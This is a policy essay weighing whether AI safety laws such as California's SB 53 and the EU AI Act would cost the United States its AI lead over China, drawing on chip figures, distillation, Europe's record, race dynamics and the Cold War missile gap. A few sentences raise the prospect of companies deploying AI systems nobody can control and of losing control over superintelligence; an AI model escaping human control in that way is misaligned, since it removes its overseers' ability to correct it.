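Many AI abilities spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open models now come mostly from China. *The ATOM Report* (2026) dates the change to December 2024, when Chinese open models overtook American ones. No American safety law like SB 53 was in force then, so such a law can't have caused the change. Leading American companies mostly kept their best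 models closed.

Some Chinese AI progress relies on copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of it "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Developers copy a model through distillation, training another model on its answers. If the committee is right, a rule that delayed American releases would also delay some of the copying, so China would gain less than the length of the delay. A rule that slowed work inside the companies but did not change release dates would not have this effect.

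A shortage of chips holds China back more than any rule does. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects 2.2% for 2027. Abiri counters that DeepSeek trained a strong model on a few thousand restricted chips. Its reported training cost was $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though the $6 million leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent on development. But a company with ten times as many chips can benefit from the same efficient methods.

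### Companies that threatened to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several EU cities. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. That bill never became law, but SB 53 did, which allows a partial test of the warning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their headquarters in the state after SB 53 took effect.

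Companies have more often withheld products. Google released its Bard chatbot in most of the world two months before it reached the EU in July 2023. Meta did not offer European users some Llama models that can process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The main worry in both cases was data protection, not the danger of powerful AI. Still, Europeans waited for products or went without them. A threat to withhold a product is also more believable than a threat to give up a market of 450 million people.

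### Europe as evidence for the claim

Europe is the best example for people who think regulation makes a region fall behind in AI. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission found that about 70% of the most important AI models since 2017 came from the United States. Nearly 30% of the European startups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi counted around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

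There is good evidence that some digital rules reduce innovation. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen studied Google's app store after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, but halving the number of new apps is a large effect compared with those economists have found for environmental rules.

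The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that such rules impose real costs, especially on small firms, but thinks other causes matter far more. As Abiri summarises her argument, European startups struggle to raise money in shallow, divided capital markets, bankruptcy law punishes founders who fail, immigration rules keep out talented people, and rigid labour laws make it hard to change course. Draghi also blamed Europe's divided markets and lack of investment, so he and Bradford disagree less than people who quote them suggest.

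The timing supports Bradford's view. Europe had fallen behind in search engines, social networks and cloud computing before the GDPR, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Companies may have held back earlier because they expected the rules, but the Commission did not propose the Act until 2021, when the leading American developers were already well established. China is hard to reconcile with the opposite view, because it required chatbots to pass a state assessment before release and still came second in AI.

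The type of rule matters as well. Alexander worries much more about laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, than about safety tests for the biggest models. Colorado's law would make schools, hospitals and small businesses assess whether their AI discriminates, and he fears that many would choose not to use AI. Europe's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, also govern how AI is used. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

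The postponement shows that European officials take Draghi's complaint seriously. It is weaker evidence that the complaint is true, since governments have also delayed bank rules because other governments had done so. The postponement also left the main safety duties for the most capable models in force. Europe's experience is therefore good evidence that broad digital regulation can hold back small companies, but little evidence that testing a few giant models would give China the lead.

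### Whether losing the lead would be decisive

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America should stay ahead in AI. He expected AI to improve itself rapidly until it far exceeded human ability, and thought whoever built such AI first could dominate the world. He also wanted time for safety, and argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of that lead to take extra care. He had not yet launched his hedge fund, which invests in chips, energy and data centres, when he made this argument.

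Abiri replies that rushing would make America less safe even if it won the race. In the near term, weak rules leave people exposed to hacking and disinformation. As models improve, they could help small groups make biological weapons. In the longer run, companies might deploy systems that nobody can control. Rivals soon acquire the same abilities, so America would take on a permanent danger for a brief advantage. The gap in this argument is that American rules reduce only the risks that American developers create. An open Chinese model without safeguards could still help someone in America make a weapon.

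Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, questions whether China is in the race at all. His 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is the source of the passage about a fictional race in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, a view he repeats in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. If he is right, a rule that slowed all of those companies equally would mostly affect the race between them, and the country would lose much less than each company fears losing by slowing down alone.

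An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives evidence for this. China's main AI plan aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt at either would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to it. A government planning a secret project also would not announce it. The evidence shows that China had no visible crash programme by the spring of 2026, but it does not rule out a later one.

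Some critics accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still oppose a race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a race defeats itself, because if the winner could disarm everyone else, countries that are behind have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this might happen. AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and fear of losing that ability could make leaders quicker to fire. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. If he is right, war is less likely, but the race is also less likely to produce the decisive victory that would justify it.

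A lead could matter without being decisive. Better hacking models let a country find flaws in its own systems and its rival's several months earlier, and the test of Kimi K3 suggests that America has this advantage. That benefit should be weighed against a safety rule, but it does not justify treating even a short delay as a national disaster.

### Remedies that protect the lead

A government that fears losing its lead can protect it better by limiting chip sales and smuggling than by dropping safety rules. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. With large-scale sales of advanced chips to China, America would add only about twice as much.

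By the conversion used earlier, cutting America's advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten its lead by 8 to 17 months, while the safety laws would shorten it by 3 to 6 days. The conversion probably overstates the loss, since by that measure a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of one to two years, and the measured lead is seven or eight months. But even half that loss would be many times the loss from the laws. The American government has nevertheless allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The office that polices smuggling had about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

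Better security would also help, because a developer loses its lead at once if its model is stolen. The House committee recommended sharing information about threats and penalizing companies that extract capabilities from American models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. SB 53, a safety law, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, so at least one of its requirements may lengthen the lead.

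An agreement with China would place both countries under limits, but it is the least certain remedy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that each side would need to check the other's compliance and might refuse inspections. Better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, where inspectors would not find them. The paper suggests that joint research on safety might succeed even if limits fail, since whoever builds superintelligence first would then know more about controlling it. Talk of racing makes both harder. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that America's plan to "achieve global dominance in AI" undercut people in China who wanted safeguards.

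The claim that only a weaker rule would work is therefore the least convincing link for laws such as SB 53. It is more plausible for a long mandatory delay, because export controls would have to stay in place for years to make up for the lost time, and governments change them often.

### How AI differs from the earlier industries

Delay is a more serious objection to AI rules than it was to chemical rules. A company that took 18 months to comply with the vinyl chloride limit could keep selling plastic in the meantime, but 18 months is more than twice America's lead in AI. However, while a closed factory seldom reopens, an AI company that falls behind can catch up with its next model.

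A lead in AI might also compound. Suppose AI triples the speed of research, and America reaches that point seven months before China. In those seven months, America would make as much progress as it used to make in 21, so a safety rule that took up one month would lose three months of progress at the old speed. This strengthens the competitiveness argument. But researchers would also have a third as much time to check each new ability, so a month of caution would be more valuable too. America's lead in months has not clearly grown since 2023.

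The rival in AI is military, and losing a war is much worse than having to buy foreign chemicals, so a smaller chance of losing ground can justify weakening a rule. But claims about military rivals also deserve more suspicion than claims about exporters, because the relevant facts are often secret and the people who know them may work for organisations that want a bigger budget.

Finally, the harm may be irreversible. Congress can repeal a chemicals law if factories leave, but no law would undo lasting domination by a hostile government. No law would undo the release of an engineered virus or the loss of control over a superintelligent system either. Irreversibility makes both kinds of error worse, so it isn't enough to decide which to risk. Suppose a rule raises the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to 11% and lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 3%. If the two outcomes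 are equally bad, the rule is worth having. If it instead raised the chance of domination from 10% to 14%, the added risk would exceed the reduction and the rule wouldn't be worth having.

### The missile gap and the Soviet bomb

The American fear of a "missile gap" from 1957 to 1961 is a closer precedent than any factory closure. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies, the Air Force and newspaper columnists such as Joseph Alsop tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would have.

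| Source | Date | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop | 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| National intelligence estimate | August 1958 | 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| National intelligence estimate | June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| The Air Force's dissent | June 1961 | 120 |
| The Army's and Navy's dissent | June 1961 | Only a few |
| National intelligence estimate, after more satellite photographs | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
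| Historians' usual figure | 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate was more than a hundred times too high. The dissents followed each service's interests, since the Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the first fears were reasonable, because the Soviet Union had tested its missile first and the analysts could not see into its factories. They went wrong by assuming that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could.

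People who judge China's AI plans by its talent and money could make the same mistake. They have better evidence than the analysts of 1958, because anyone can test a released Chinese model. But they can't see what China's government intends or what its companies have kept to themselves.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. His administration soon learned that America was ahead, but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Fear of a gap was not the only cause of this arms race, but it helped start it.

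Sometimes the rival programme people fear is real. In September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. Soviet scientists had already tested one on 29 August. Anyone who had dismissed warnings about a Soviet bomb as self-interested would have been badly wrong.

The United States held a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, far longer than its present lead in AI, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Soviet Union caught up with the help of spies, not because Americans had worked too cautiously. Klaus Fuchs and others gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb, which historians usually think saved it a year or two.
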